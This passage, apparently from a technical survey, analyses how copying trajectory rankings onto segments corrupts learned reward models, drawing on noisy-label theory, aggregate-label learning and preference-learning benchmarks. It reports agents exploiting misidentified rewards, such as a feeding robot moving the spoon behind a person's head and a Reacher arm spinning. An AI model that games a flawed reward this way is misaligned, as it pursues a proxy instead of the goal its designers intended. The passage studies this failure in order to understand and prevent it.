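The error rate depends on the gap between the two trajectories' averages. For twelve runs whose averages are evenly spaced 0.1 apart, with $s = 1$ and independent steps, labels on 50-step segments are wrong 31% of the time for neighbours in the ranking, 16% for runs two places apart and 7% for runs three places apart. The average over all 66 pairs is only 8.8%, but the eleven neighbouring pairs account for 58% of the errors. This explains why Brown and colleagues could make D-REX more stable by discarding runs with similar noise levels, which they call "eliminating negative samples". Because the label noise changes from pair to pair, the Bradley–Terry match holds only within one pair of runs.

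The mislabelled segments are mainly the best parts of bad runs and the worst parts of good runs. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $L = 50$, suppose the worse run contains an excellent manoeuvre, a segment whose return is two standard deviations above that run's segment average. Copying the run's label makes this segment the loser in every comparison with segments from the better run, which is wrong about 90% of the time. A segment two standard deviations below the average is mislabelled in only 0.3% of its comparisons.

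A segment's position in time can cause label errors even when the play has no randomness. Suppose the players in the earlier example, whose games ended with 900 and 600 points, both score faster as the game goes on, with the scoring rate rising in a straight line from zero. At any given moment, the better player is scoring one and a half times as fast. But if segments start at random times, the worse run's segment often comes from later in the game, and a third of all short segment pairs get a flipped label. T-REX's start-time rule would remove all of these errors, though it also makes elapsed time a useful cue for the reward model.

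Labels from the same trajectory tend to be wrong together. In the 31% example, if one label involving a particular segment is wrong, another label comparing that segment with a different, independent segment of the other run is wrong 53% of the time. Neighbouring segments overlap, so a lucky stretch affects many of them. These correlated errors are the main difference between copying and the noisy judge in the Bradley–Terry model. Copying mislabels 90% of the comparisons involving the unusually good segment from the worse run. A noisy judge with the same overall error rate would get about 29% of them wrong, because it draws each answer independently, with probabilities that depend on the two segments.

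For most Atari games, Brown and colleagues used about 91 segment pairs per pair of episodes. Each episode is in 11 of the 66 episode pairs, so it contributes to about 1,000 labels. Any peculiarity of that episode, such as an odd starting position or a tendency to stay on the left of the screen, is treated the same way in all of them. Random flips would affect such a feature equally in both directions.

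Finally, ranking two runs in the wrong order reverses the label on every pair of segments cut from them, so a flip rate of $f$ becomes $1 - f$ when there are no ties. For neighbouring runs in the twelve-run example, the rate rises from 31% to 69%. Swapping the best and worst runs raises it from almost zero to almost 100%.

In T-REX, the crowd gave 20 wrong answers out of 54 on Beam Rider. If 6,000 segment pairs were spread evenly across those 54 answers, the wrong ones would determine about 2,200 labels. Drawing more segments from the same episodes can't reduce that share.

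### The five disturbances in B-Pref

Researchers usually test robustness to bad preferences with *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark in which a program simulates the human teacher. It covers two walking tasks, with segments of 50 steps, and two robot-arm tasks, with segments of 25. The program has access to the true rewards and, in its perfect form, always picks the segment with the higher return. Lee and colleagues then alter its answers in five ways.

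| Disturbance | What the program does | Setting | How it compares with inherited labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic choice | Chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with returns multiplied by $\beta$ | $\beta = 1$ | Errors depend on the gap between the segments, but $\beta$ is the same for all pairs and each answer is a separate draw |
| Myopia | Gives less weight to earlier steps of the segment | Factor of 0.9 per step | Errors depend on content and can recur with the same segment, but position in the full run plays no part |
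| Mistakes | Reverses the answer at random | 10% of answers | Has none of the features described above |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both returns are low | Adaptive threshold | Adds no wrong labels; copying never skips |
| Ties | Splits the preference equally if the returns are close | Adaptive threshold | Adds no wrong labels; copying never records a tie |

The threshold for skipping and ties is 10% of the current agent's average return over a segment's length. The myopia setting is quite strong, with the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carrying about 65% of the weight.

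All five disturbances act on a teacher who compares segments directly. The teacher doesn't use the full trajectories, so the labels can't inherit errors from a wrong ranking of runs or depend on how the rest of a segment's run went. Myopia comes closest to producing the clustered errors of copied labels, because a myopic teacher misjudges a segment with a strong start and a weak finish in many of the comparisons that include it. But that error comes from inside the segment, and a good segment from a bad run still gets credit if it ends well.

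The stochastic teacher resembles copying in form but can be far more accurate. On the 50-step segments from the 31% example, a teacher with $\beta = 1$ would get about 5% of the comparisons wrong. To match the error rate of the copied labels, the teacher would need $\beta = 0.1$ for that pair of runs, and a different value for a pair with a different gap.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, that learn a reward from preferences while the agent trains. Both did fairly well when the teacher was perfect, skipped queries or recorded ties, but often did poorly when it chose stochastically or made mistakes. Softening every label, so that training aimed for 95% confidence instead of 100%, helped only slightly.

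On Quadruped, a harder task with a four-legged walking robot, recording ties or skipping queries worked better than always getting a strict and correct preference. This suggests that copying trajectory labels may work poorly when rewards are rare, because copying puts a strict order on segments that a sensible judge would call equal. Lee and colleagues used only dense rewards, which arrive throughout the run, and left sparse rewards for later work, so their benchmark doesn't measure how poorly copying would work in that case.

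### What a robustness claim covers

Researchers still regularly use B-Pref's disturbances. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022) tests its method with B-Pref's perfect teacher and all five imperfect ones. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the disturbances to yes-or-no judgments of single segments by comparing each segment's score with a threshold.

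*To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) applies all five at once, a harder test than the original ones, which applied them one at a time. Its program gives late steps more weight, skips a pair or calls it a tie where the thresholds apply, makes a stochastic choice, and then independently flips 10% of the strict answers. But it sets $\beta = 12$ for 25-step segments whose weighted returns can't exceed about 9.3. A difference of 0.5 between two weighted returns then makes the stochastic choice right 99.8% of the time, so most of the wrong answers on clear cases must come from myopia and the 10% random flips.

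Kim and Choi found that their method still outperformed the alternatives with these labels. This is useful evidence about how the method performs when people misjudge segments, but weak evidence about how it performs when segments inherit labels from their trajectories, even if the overall error rates match.

The same caution applies to methods that filter out bad labels. *RIME* (2024) tests its filter with B-Pref's scripted teachers. The filter trusts labels that agree with the reward model's current predictions and reverses labels that strongly disagree. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) describes RIME as performing well with up to 30% of labels wrong, which is close to the 31% in the simple model, but those errors are uniform random flips. A misranked pair of runs produces many wrong labels that support one another,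 so they may not strongly disagree with the reward model's predictions. This is an inference from how the filter works, since these tests did not use copied labels.

### Errors that depend on content

Li and colleagues model the problem more closely by making the chance of a flip depend on the two segments. They write it as a function $N(\tau_1, \tau_2)$, which would be constant for random flips. In one version, similar segments are more likely to get a wrong label. Another flips the labels of the pairs for which the reward model predicts the most similar returns. A third ties errors to large differences in the robot's joint torques, on the reasoning that jerky motion is hard to judge. Hybrid versions combine these rules.

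RIME was trained on three simulated walking and running robots with 10% to 40% of the labels wrong. At 10%, content-dependent errors gave a lower final score than random flips in 20 of 24 comparisons, or 83%. The share was 46% at 20% noise, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. The individual comparisons are unreliable, because each score averages only five runs and many of the differences are smaller than the spread between runs. The results still show that the error rate alone is not enough to predict how much the errors lower the score.

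Which kind of error does more harm depends on the task. With 30% of labels wrong, agents on HalfCheetah scored 473 when the flips were random and 182 when the flips went to the pairs the reward model scored as closest. On Walker, they scored 363 under random flips and 498 under the targeted ones. Filtering out suspect labels did not reliably help either. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, RIME, which filters labels, usually did not beat all three algorithms that have no explicit filter.

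Some concentrated errors are fairly harmless. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, Li and colleagues had a small vision-language model compare images, and it got 45.8% of the comparisons wrong. The agent still reached a return of −201 (closer to zero is better), compared with −2,237 when labels were flipped at random at the same rate. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of nearly identical images, where a wrong order does little harm.

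A larger model got only 7% of the labels wrong, but the agent trained on them scored −158, worse than the −22 scored with 7% of labels flipped at random. The larger models had only one training run each, so this reversal may be due to chance. *TREND* (2025) also found that up to 40% of labels from vision-language models can be wrong, and it likewise expects mistakes when two behaviours are similar.

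Errors in copied labels are most common when the two segments are nearly equal, as in CartPole, and those errors should do the least harm. But copying can also mark a brilliant manoeuvre as the worse segment because it came from a losing game, and a judge comparing the two segments would probably get that pair right. In the 31% example, the returns differ by 6.4 on average in wrongly labelled pairs and by 10.1 in correctly labelled ones. The wrongly labelled pairs are therefore closer in return on average, but many of them are not near-ties.

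Work on language models has moved in the same direction. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, object to earlier methods that assume a fixed flip rate for all comparisons. They give each pair of responses its own flip probability $\varepsilon$. If $p$ is the probability of a preference before any flip, the probability of seeing it in the data is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

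A small model estimates $\varepsilon$ from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their text is, and how far apart their implied rewards are. When $\varepsilon$ is above one half, training pushes against the recorded label.

Xu and colleagues designed this formula for people who judge complete responses, but it could also describe copied labels. The designer would have better clues to $\varepsilon$ than text length, such as how far apart two runs are in the ranking and when each segment starts. The hard part would be finding the good segments in bad runs, where $\varepsilon$ can be close to 1, because that requires an estimate of the segment's own quality, which the reward model is supposed to learn.

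The formula also leaves out the links between labels. Xu et al. and Li et al. both model errors one comparison at a time, so neither paper represents the case where a single mistaken ranking determines the labels of 91 segment pairs.

Researchers can test copied errors directly, without a new noise model, when a simulator supplies the true rewards. They can cut the runs into segments, copy the labels to them, and count the flips and ties. They can then train one reward model on the copied labels and another on the same segment pairs with randomly placed errors at the same rates, and compare the two models.

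## When does averaging remove the errors, and what remains?

Averaging over many segments removes errors that affect good and bad segments alike, but not errors that depend on what a segment contains. For example, if the best players share a pointless habit, copying each trajectory's label to its segments credits the habit every time it appears, and more recordings of the same kind only make the reward model more confident in rewarding it.

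### Independent errors keep the order

Suppose a careful judge would prefer segment A to segment B with probability $p$, and a coin toss then reverses the answer with probability $\eta$, independently each time. With one flip rate for every pair, the formula from Xu and colleagues simplifies, and the recorded label favours A with probability

$$p' = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,p$$

As long as $\eta$ is below one half, a larger $p$ still gives a larger $p'$, so the order stays the same. The margin over one half is multiplied by $1-2\eta$. At $\eta = 0.31$, the flip rate in the earlier example with 50-step segments, a 100% preference becomes 69%, and a 60% preference becomes 53.8%.

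Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss also preserves the order. If every pair of segments is compared equally often, the loss is lowest when the scores rank the segments by the share of comparisons each one wins. Flipping labels at random with probability $\eta < 1/2$ changes a share $w$ to $\eta + (1-2\eta)w$, which keeps the ranking but shrinks the gaps between shares.

Smaller margins take more data to detect. The random error in an average of $m$ labels falls with $\sqrt{m}$, so a margin that shrinks by $1-2\eta$ needs about $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many labels:

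| Labels that are wrong, $\eta$ | Data needed, compared with clean labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 31% | 6.9 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |
| 47% | 278 times |

The same factor appears in the classic theory of noisy labels. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied how to pick a yes-or-no rule when each label is wrong independently with probability $\eta$. Their running example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from searches that sometimes miss the contraband. A rule that misjudges a share $d$ of travellers will disagree with the recorded labels at a rate of

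$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,d$$

The true rule disagrees at rate $\eta$, and any rule with an error of at least $\varepsilon$ disagrees at least $\varepsilon(1-2\eta)$ more often. So the official can simply choose the rule with the fewest disagreements, given enough travellers to make that gap visible. With $N$ candidate rules and an acceptable failure probability of $\delta$, it is enough to have

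$$m = \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

labels. For 1,000 candidate rules, 80% accuracy and 98% confidence, the formula gives about 580 clean labels, 4,000 labels at 31% noise and 58,000 at 45%.

Whether the errors are independent matters a great deal. Angluin and Laird contrast their result with one by Kearns and Li from 1987, in which an adversary chooses the errors. For most kinds of rule, no method can then get the error below $\varepsilon$ once the share of bad examples reaches $\varepsilon$. A learner can therefore reach 99% accuracy with 31% of its labels flipped at random, but an adversary can prevent this by corrupting 1% of them. Errors in copied labels fall between these two cases, because nobody picks them to do damage but they depend on the content of the segments.

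Designers who know the error rate can correct the loss directly. Natarajan, Tewari and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, did this for labels that flip independently at a rate that may differ between the two classes. In a comparison, it is arbitrary which segment comes first, so a single rate will do, and their corrected loss becomes

$$\tilde\ell(y) = \frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell(y) - \eta\,\ell(-y)}{1-2\eta}$$

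where $\ell(y)$ is the ordinary loss for the recorded answer and $\ell(-y)$ is the loss for the opposite answer. Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on the true answer. On one synthetic dataset, their methods were more than 88% accurate with 40% of the labels corrupted. The drawback, as *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) points out, is that most such corrections require the error rates. Copied labels have no single rate to plug in.

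Reward learning may not need the correction. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which uses noisy labels to classify telescope data, explains that the best scoring function for this kind of noise can be learned directly from the noisy labels. The only difficulty is choosing the cut-off between the classes, which a reward model doesn't need.

### Where the guarantee stops

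Very simple reward models can fail even when label flips are independent. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) cites a 2008 result by Long and Servedio that, for some datasets, symmetric noise makes linear models trained with common convex losses, including the logistic loss, no better than random guessing. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) makes the same point about low-capacity models and adds that even mild noise can cause the failure. The favourable results assume a model flexible enough to represent the true pattern, which is more plausible for a neural network than for a weighted sum of a few features.

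Copied labels also aren't independent, so drawing seven times as many segment pairs from the same twelve trajectories doesn't give seven times as much evidence. Getting that much evidence requires more trajectories.

Finally, the error rate has to be below one half for each kind of segment, not just on average. Above one half, as Angluin and Laird note, the labels support the opposite of the true rule. Copying can easily produce such rates. About 90% of the labels were wrong for the excellent manoeuvre from the worse run. If players in good runs make the same manoeuvre, its wins there offset the undeserved losses. If it occurs mostly in bad runs, the reward model learns that it is bad, and more data strengthens that conclusion.

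### What unlimited copying estimates

It is easier to see what copying converges to when the copied label is a number instead of a rank. If every segment gets the return of its whole trajectory as its label, and the scores are fit by squared error, then the best score for a given kind of segment is the average of its labels, which is the average return of the trajectories it came from.

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng gave almost the same quantity a name. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, define the *guidance reward* of taking action $a$ in state $s$ as

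$$r_g(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau) \,\big|\, \tau \text{ contains } (s,a)\big]$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the return of trajectory $\tau$. The average runs over the trajectories of a *behaviour policy*, meaning whatever agent or person produced the recordings. The definition counts a trajectory once however often $(s,a)$ occurs in it, while copying counts it once per occurrence.

They derive this formula by smoothing the objective, replacing each trajectory's own return with the average return of trajectories that share a state-action pair with it. They then show that maximizing the smoothed objective is ordinary reinforcement learning with $r_g$ as the reward. They also call the guidance reward uniform credit assignment, since it amounts to spreading each return evenly over its trajectory and averaging what each step receives.

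Whether the copied scores have the right order depends on the other segments in the same trajectories. Let $r(x)$ be the true reward of a segment of kind $x$. Let $o(x)$ be the average return of everything else in the trajectories where $x$ occurs. Since a return is a sum, the copied score is

$$c(x) = r(x) + o(x)$$

and for two kinds of segment

$$c(x) - c(y) = \big[r(x) - r(y)\big] + \big[o(x) - o(y)\big]$$

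If the other segments in the runs containing $x$ are as good on average as those in the runs containing $y$, the second bracket is zero and copying gets both the order and the size of the difference right. This would happen if someone cut up all the runs and recombined the segments at random. If good segments tend to occur alongside other good segments, copying still gets the order right but exaggerates the gap. This is probably true of runs from training checkpoints.

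Copying a trajectory's score to its segments ranks a worse segment above a better one when the other segments in the worse one's trajectories are better in total by more than the true difference between the two. This can happen easily because small differences add up over a long trajectory. Suppose each trajectory has 20 segments, and the other 19 in the trajectories containing $x$ are each better by 0.1 on average than those in the trajectories containing $y$. This adds 1.9 to the score of $x$ relative to $y$, so $x$ ranks higher even if it is truly worse by any amount less than 1.9.

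Segments sometimes appear in successful trajectories because they help cause the success. For example, a player earns no points for picking up a key, but the key opens a door that leads to points later. Copying the trajectory's label to its segments gives picking up the key some credit for those points, which helps an agent that would otherwise have no reason to pick it up. But the formula for $c(x)$ doesn't distinguish a segment that causes later success from one that merely accompanies it.

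### A worthless segment that ranks first

Suppose a game has three kinds of segment. G earns a reward of 1, while M and C earn nothing and have no effect on what follows. M could be a nervous habit of the best player, such as jumping on the spot. There are three recordings of ten segments each:

| Trajectory | G | M | C | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Middle | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
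| Worst | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

G occurs twice in a trajectory with a return of 2 and once in a trajectory with a return of 1, so its copied labels average $(2+2+1)/3 = 1.67$. M occurs only in the best trajectory, so all four of its labels are 2. The labels on the 23 copies of C average $(4 \times 2 + 9 \times 1 + 10 \times 0)/23 = 0.74$.

| Segment | True reward | Average return of the rest of the trajectory | Copied score |
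|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| G | 1 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| C | 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

M ranks first even though it is worthless. An agent trained on these scores would fill its ten segments with M, for a predicted return of 20 and a true return of 0. Ten copies of G would have a true return of 10 but a predicted return of only 16.7.

Checking the model against the ranking wouldn't reveal the problem, because the predicted returns of the three recordings, 14.3, 8.3 and 7.4, are in the correct order. A million recordings in the same proportions would give the same averages. Counting each trajectory once, as the guidance reward does, changes the scores to 2 for M, 1.5 for G and 1 for C, but not their order.

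Labelling segments by their trajectory's rank instead of its return doesn't help either. M occurs only in the best trajectory, so it wins every comparison it enters, and the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as M's score rises without limit. G loses some of its comparisons because one of its three copies comes from the middle trajectory.

The error comes entirely from copying each trajectory's label onto its segments. The labels on the three trajectories are all correct, and fitting their totals recovers the true rewards of exactly 1, 0 and 0.

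Recording one run of ten Ms, with a reported return of 0, would also correct the order. M's labels would then average $8/14 = 0.57$, below the averages for G and C.

### Why copied returns can still train good agents

Gangwani and colleagues built an algorithm, Iterative Relative Credit Refinement (IRCR), that gets such corrective recordings automatically. In its simplest form, it keeps a list for each state–action pair of the returns of all past episodes that included the pair. When the agent takes an action, its reward is the average of the list for that state–action pair, rescaled so that the worst return so far counts as 0 and the best as 1. At the end of the episode, the algorithm adds the new return to the list of every pair the agent visited.

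In robot tasks, where exact states rarely repeat, the algorithm stores the episode's return with each step and uses the rescaled return as that step's reward, so each reward comes from a single trajectory. There is no separate reward network. The averaging happens in the network that estimates long-term value, because it has to output similar values for similar steps.

In the IRCR experiments, simulated robots received their whole return at the last step and nothing before it. TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, scored 235 on Hopper and −123 on HalfCheetah when trained on these delayed rewards, and 2,981 and 6,844 when trained on copied returns. On a task in which a robot arm inserts a peg into a hole, copying returns improved the score of Soft Actor-Critic, another standard algorithm, from 104 to 160, where random actions scored 90. On the locomotion tasks, agents trained on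 copied returns also learned faster than agents that used a Transformer network trained to divide up the return.

These gains are large, but IRCR obtains a true return for every new episode, whereas T-REX learns from a fixed set of recordings. If the agent starts repeating a worthless M, the low returns of those episodes lower M's average. In reward learning from human judgments, a person would have to judge every new episode, and even the paper's simple grid-world experiment ran for 15,000 episodes.

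The correction isn't guaranteed. Gangwani and colleagues warn that if the behaviour policy gets stuck in one region, "deceptive" guidance rewards can trap the learning agent there too. They saw no such case in their experiments, and they give no proof that the method converges to the best policy.

Their small worked example can't go wrong in this way. An agent makes two choices in a row, and its return is 3 if it picks the right option both times and 1 otherwise. If every combination is equally common, the right options each get a guidance reward of 2 and the wrong ones get 1. The right options would still rank higher with any other mixture of the four combinations, because a wrong option, unlike M, never appears in a successful trajectory and so always gets 1.

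### Copying as a penalty on telling segments apart

The same trade-off appears in the statistics of aggregate labels, where the learner sees only the average response of each bag of instances. *Learning from Aggregate responses* (Javanmard, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of fitting a model to such data. The *instance-level loss* compares each instance's prediction with the bag's label, which amounts to copying that label to every instance. The *bag-level loss* compares only the average prediction with the label.

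For squared loss, there is an exact relation between the two. Take a bag of $k$ members with average label $\bar y$, individual predictions $f_i$ and average prediction $\bar f$. Then

$$\frac1k\sum_i(\bar y - f_i)^2 = (\bar y-\bar f)^2 + \frac1k\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2$$

because the deviations $f_i - \bar f$ sum to zero and the cross term vanishes. The left side is the instance-level loss and the first term on the right is the bag-level loss. The last term is the variance of the predictions within the bag. Copying therefore does the same thing as fitting the average, plus a penalty for giving different scores to members of the same bag.

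Over $m$ bags, the penalty equals

$$\frac{1}{2mk^2}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{i,j\in B_a}(f_i-f_j)^2$$

where $B_a$ is bag $a$ and the sum includes each pair in both orders. The lemma in the paper has $1/k$ in front of the sum, which is a slip. For one bag with predictions 0 and 2, the variance is 1, and the formula above gives 1 while the printed one gives 4. The slip doesn't affect the paper's main argument that copying adds a regularizer, a term that favours simpler solutions.

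The penalty doesn't depend on the labels, so it applies even when the segments really differ, and this works against credit assignment. In the G, M and C example, dividing each return by ten gives the average labels 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The true rewards fit these averages perfectly, but their penalty is 0.083. The copied scores, also divided by ten, have a total loss of 0.0044. Minimizing the instance-level loss therefore favours the copied scores, which rank M first, over the true rewards.

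The exact identity holds only for squared loss. For other convex losses, Javanmard and colleagues prove that the instance-level loss is at least as large as the bag-level one. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the difference between two scores, so a similar argument applies to T-REX. The loss averaged over segment pairs is at least the loss of the average difference. When the differences vary little from pair to pair, the excess is roughly

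$$\tfrac12\, p(1-p)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in predicted return between the two segments and $p$ is the predicted probability at its average. This extension is an inference from the shape of the loss, and the paper doesn't discuss rankings.

### When the penalty is worth paying

A penalty that biases the estimate can still improve predictions when labels are few or noisy. Javanmard and colleagues analyze this for a linear model, in which each response is a weighted sum of $d$ features plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The features are independent normal variables, the squared weights sum to 1, and the bags don't overlap and are chosen independently of the data. The number of instances $n$ and $d$ both grow large, with $n/d$ fixed at $\psi$.

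The error of each method then has two parts, a squared bias that would remain with noise-free labels and a variance that comes from the noise. The bag-level estimate is unbiased and has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\psi/k - 1}$$

Copying has squared bias and variance

$$\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)\Big(1+\frac{2-\psi}{k(\psi-1)}\Big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{k(\psi-1)}$$

For bags of five with $\psi = 10$, copying has a squared bias of 0.658 and a variance of $\sigma^2/45$, while the bag-level variance is $\sigma^2$. Copying gives the lower total error when the signal-to-noise ratio, $1/\sigma^2$ here, is below $55/37$, or about 1.49. The paper's sentence introducing this result states it backwards, but its formula and explanation both support the claim that copying is better when noise is high.

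The threshold falls quickly as data accumulates. These values are for bags of five:

| Instances per feature, $\psi$ | Squared bias of copying | Variance of copying | Bag-level variance | Copying is better below a signal-to-noise ratio of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.672 | 0.040 σ² | 5.0 σ² | 7.38 |
| 10 | 0.658 | 0.022 σ² | 1.0 σ² | 1.49 |
| 20 | 0.648 | 0.011 σ² | 0.33 σ² | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.642 | 0.002 σ² | 0.053 σ² | 0.08 |

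More data steadily reduces the variance that copying a trajectory's label to its segments was meant to control, but it barely changes the bias from copying. People are most tempted to copy labels when labels are scarce, which is therefore also when copying is most useful.

A test on the Boston Housing dataset supports the same conclusion. Javanmard and colleagues trained neural networks to predict house prices from bag averages and multiplied the penalty by a number $\rho$ between 0 (bag-level loss) and 1 (copying). The best value was 0 for bags of 80 homes, 1 for bags of 240, and somewhere between for intermediate bag sizes. The dataset has only 506 homes, so bags of 240 leave at most two labels. Designers could easily add the same multiplier to a reward model and set it by how well the model ranks held-out trajectories. But the G, M and C scores pass that kind of check, so the check wouldn't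 protect against a confounded habit.

### Trajectories are not random bags

Javanmard, Fahrbach and Mirrokni (2024), in *PriorBoost*, confirm that the bias of copying is permanent when bags are random. With unlimited data, the squared error stays at or above

$$\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)^2\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2$$

where $\theta^*$ is the vector of true weights. For bags of five, this is 64% of the squared length of $\theta^*$.

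In a random bag, a member's own response makes up $1/k$ of the average label, and the other members contribute only noise. Copying that label to every member therefore recovers $\theta^*/k$, with every weight too small by the same factor. For a reward model, this error matters less than its size suggests, because the predictions still rank the instances correctly and an agent that maximizes them would favor the same behavior as one trained on the true weights.

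Segments from a trajectory differ from those in a random bag because one player produced them all, each starts where the last one ended, and a skilled player's habits occur alongside that player's good moves. The effect of the other segments therefore does not average out. It adds more to the score of some features than others, which changes the direction of the weights as well as their length. The formula for random bags therefore overstates the harm that copying does to a ranking of random bags, and it does not measure the harm from confounded features in real runs.

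Copying a bag's label to its members causes no lasting bias when they have nearly the same true label. The PriorBoost algorithm builds such bags by predicting each instance's label with a preliminary model and grouping instances with similar predictions. It then obtains the average label of each bag, trains a better model and repeats. In a linear-regression test with about a million instances, the final model was as good as one trained on individual labels for every bag size up to 64. With random bags, the error grew with bag size.

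In *Aggregating Data for Optimal and Private Learning*, Agarwal, Makhija and colleagues (2024) find the same principle when the bag's label is the label of one random member. Their bound on the error from copying that label to every member is smallest when the grouping minimizes the variation of the true labels within bags.

Researchers can choose which recorded games to use, although they can't regroup the steps within a game. A run that is equally good throughout, such as one from a training checkpoint, is a homogeneous bag.

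### Confounded features without any copying

Confounded features can remain a problem even when segments don't inherit labels from their trajectories. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on full trajectories with the Bradley–Terry loss, so no segment inherited a label. They used error-free preferences based on the true reward. The trajectories came from an expert agent with varying amounts of random action, much as in D-REX.

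They then trained agents on the learned rewards for three tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In another task, a robot feeds a person with a spoon, and in the third, a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm. Each cell in the middle columns gives the reward model's accuracy on new pairs of trajectories, followed by the agent's success rate.

| Task | 780 pairs | 7,140 pairs | 52,326 pairs | Success with the true reward |
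|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 93.9%, 4.0% | 96.2%, 5.3% | 96.6%, 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 89.1%, 5.7% | 96.0%, 43.7% | 97.6%, 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 86.9%, 0.0% | 91.8%, 0.3% | 92.8%, 1.3% | 97.0% |

With 67 times as many comparisons, performance improved a lot on feeding but hardly at all on the other two tasks. The learned rewards scored the failing agents above the successful ones. On Reacher, the failing agent had a predicted return of 45.0, against 3.4 for the agent trained on the true reward. Poor training of the agents therefore wasn't the main cause of the failures.

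For example, the feeding robot's spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the recordings, so a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth went with better feeding. The reward model learned to give higher reward to a smaller signed distance instead of a smaller absolute one. The agent then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head, where the signed distance was negative. The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun because high speed had correlated slightly with reward in the training data.

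Tien and colleagues found that performance on Reacher improved almost steadily as they removed more irrelevant features from the reward model's input. Removing them didn't help on the feeding task, where the misleading feature was one that the true reward also uses. Hiding relevant features was very harmful. The feeding success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0% when the reward model's input left out what happened to the food. Larger networks didn't reliably help, and a penalty for leaving the training data made performance worse.

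HalfCheetah was an exception. With the largest dataset, the learned reward correctly gave a higher score to the agent trained on the true reward, although the agent trained on the learned reward still did poorly. Tien et al. explain that HalfCheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model receives directly as input. HalfCheetah is also one of the robots on which T-REX did well, so that result may be weak evidence that T-REX works on tasks with more complicated goals.

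They also added errors to the preferences. A simulated judge with Bradley–Terry noise got fewer than 3% of the Reacher comparisons wrong. Accuracy on new pairs stayed high, but the resulting agents did much worse, and more data didn't help. This is consistent with the theory of independent noise, which guarantees accuracy on examples like those in the training data. The customs official's rule might fail at a different border crossing, as Angluin and Laird mention, and an agent that maximizes a learned reward seeks out situations that the recordings don't contain.

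Copying labels probably makes confounded features a worse problem, though no experiment here tests this directly. With full trajectories, the true reward has a low loss, though training may not find it. When labels are copied, the loss can be lower for a wrong reward than for the true one, as in the G, M and C example, and then even perfect training finds the wrong reward.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents six small grid-world tasks with deliberate confounds. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. Agents in the recordings usually stop when they reach the goal, so still water is correlated with success. A reward model can learn to reward still water, which an agent can get by standing still anywhere.

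On the task with a lava barrier, standard preference learning had an average return of 8.7 over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. The runs differed mainly in whether the reward model had learned the real goal or the false one. An alternative method, IMPEC, picks the recording whose ranking should most reduce the model's uncertainty, then places it in one complete ranking. Its average return on the same task was 17.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0.

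IMPEC had a higher average than standard learning on all six tasks, but the differences were small on two of them, and the statistical evidence is modest with only five runs each. IMPEC also assumes fairly accurate preferences. It can only choose among existing recordings, so if none of them shows an agent standing still away from the goal, ranking them can't teach the reward model that doing so is worthless.

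## What has multiple-instance learning found about copying a group's label to its members?

Still water misleads a reward model because the recordings rarely show still water away from the goal. Multiple-instance learning, a branch of machine learning that dates from 1997, has a theorem about this kind of gap in the data. The field studies labelled groups ("bags") whose members ("instances") are unlabelled. Researchers call copying a bag's label to every instance *single-instance learning*.

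Research on multiple-instance learning has found that copying a group's label to its members often ranks those members about as well as methods designed for the problem. But the theory behind this result requires that one of the two labels is always right when copied, which is true of labels for safety violations but not of rankings of overall quality.

### One working key is enough

Multiple-instance learning began with drug design. A molecule can bend into many shapes, and chemists can measure whether it binds to a target but not which shape bound, so the molecule is a bag and its shapes are the instances. *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016) lists computer vision and document classification among the field's uses.

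Foulds and Frank, in *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions*, give a simpler example. A jailer has a locked door and several keychains, and a keychain is useful if at least one of its keys opens the door. If $y_i$ is 1 for a key that works and 0 for one that doesn't, the label of a keychain with $r$ keys is

$$Y = \max(y_1, \dots, y_r)$$

This is the field's classical rule: a bag is positive if at least one instance is.

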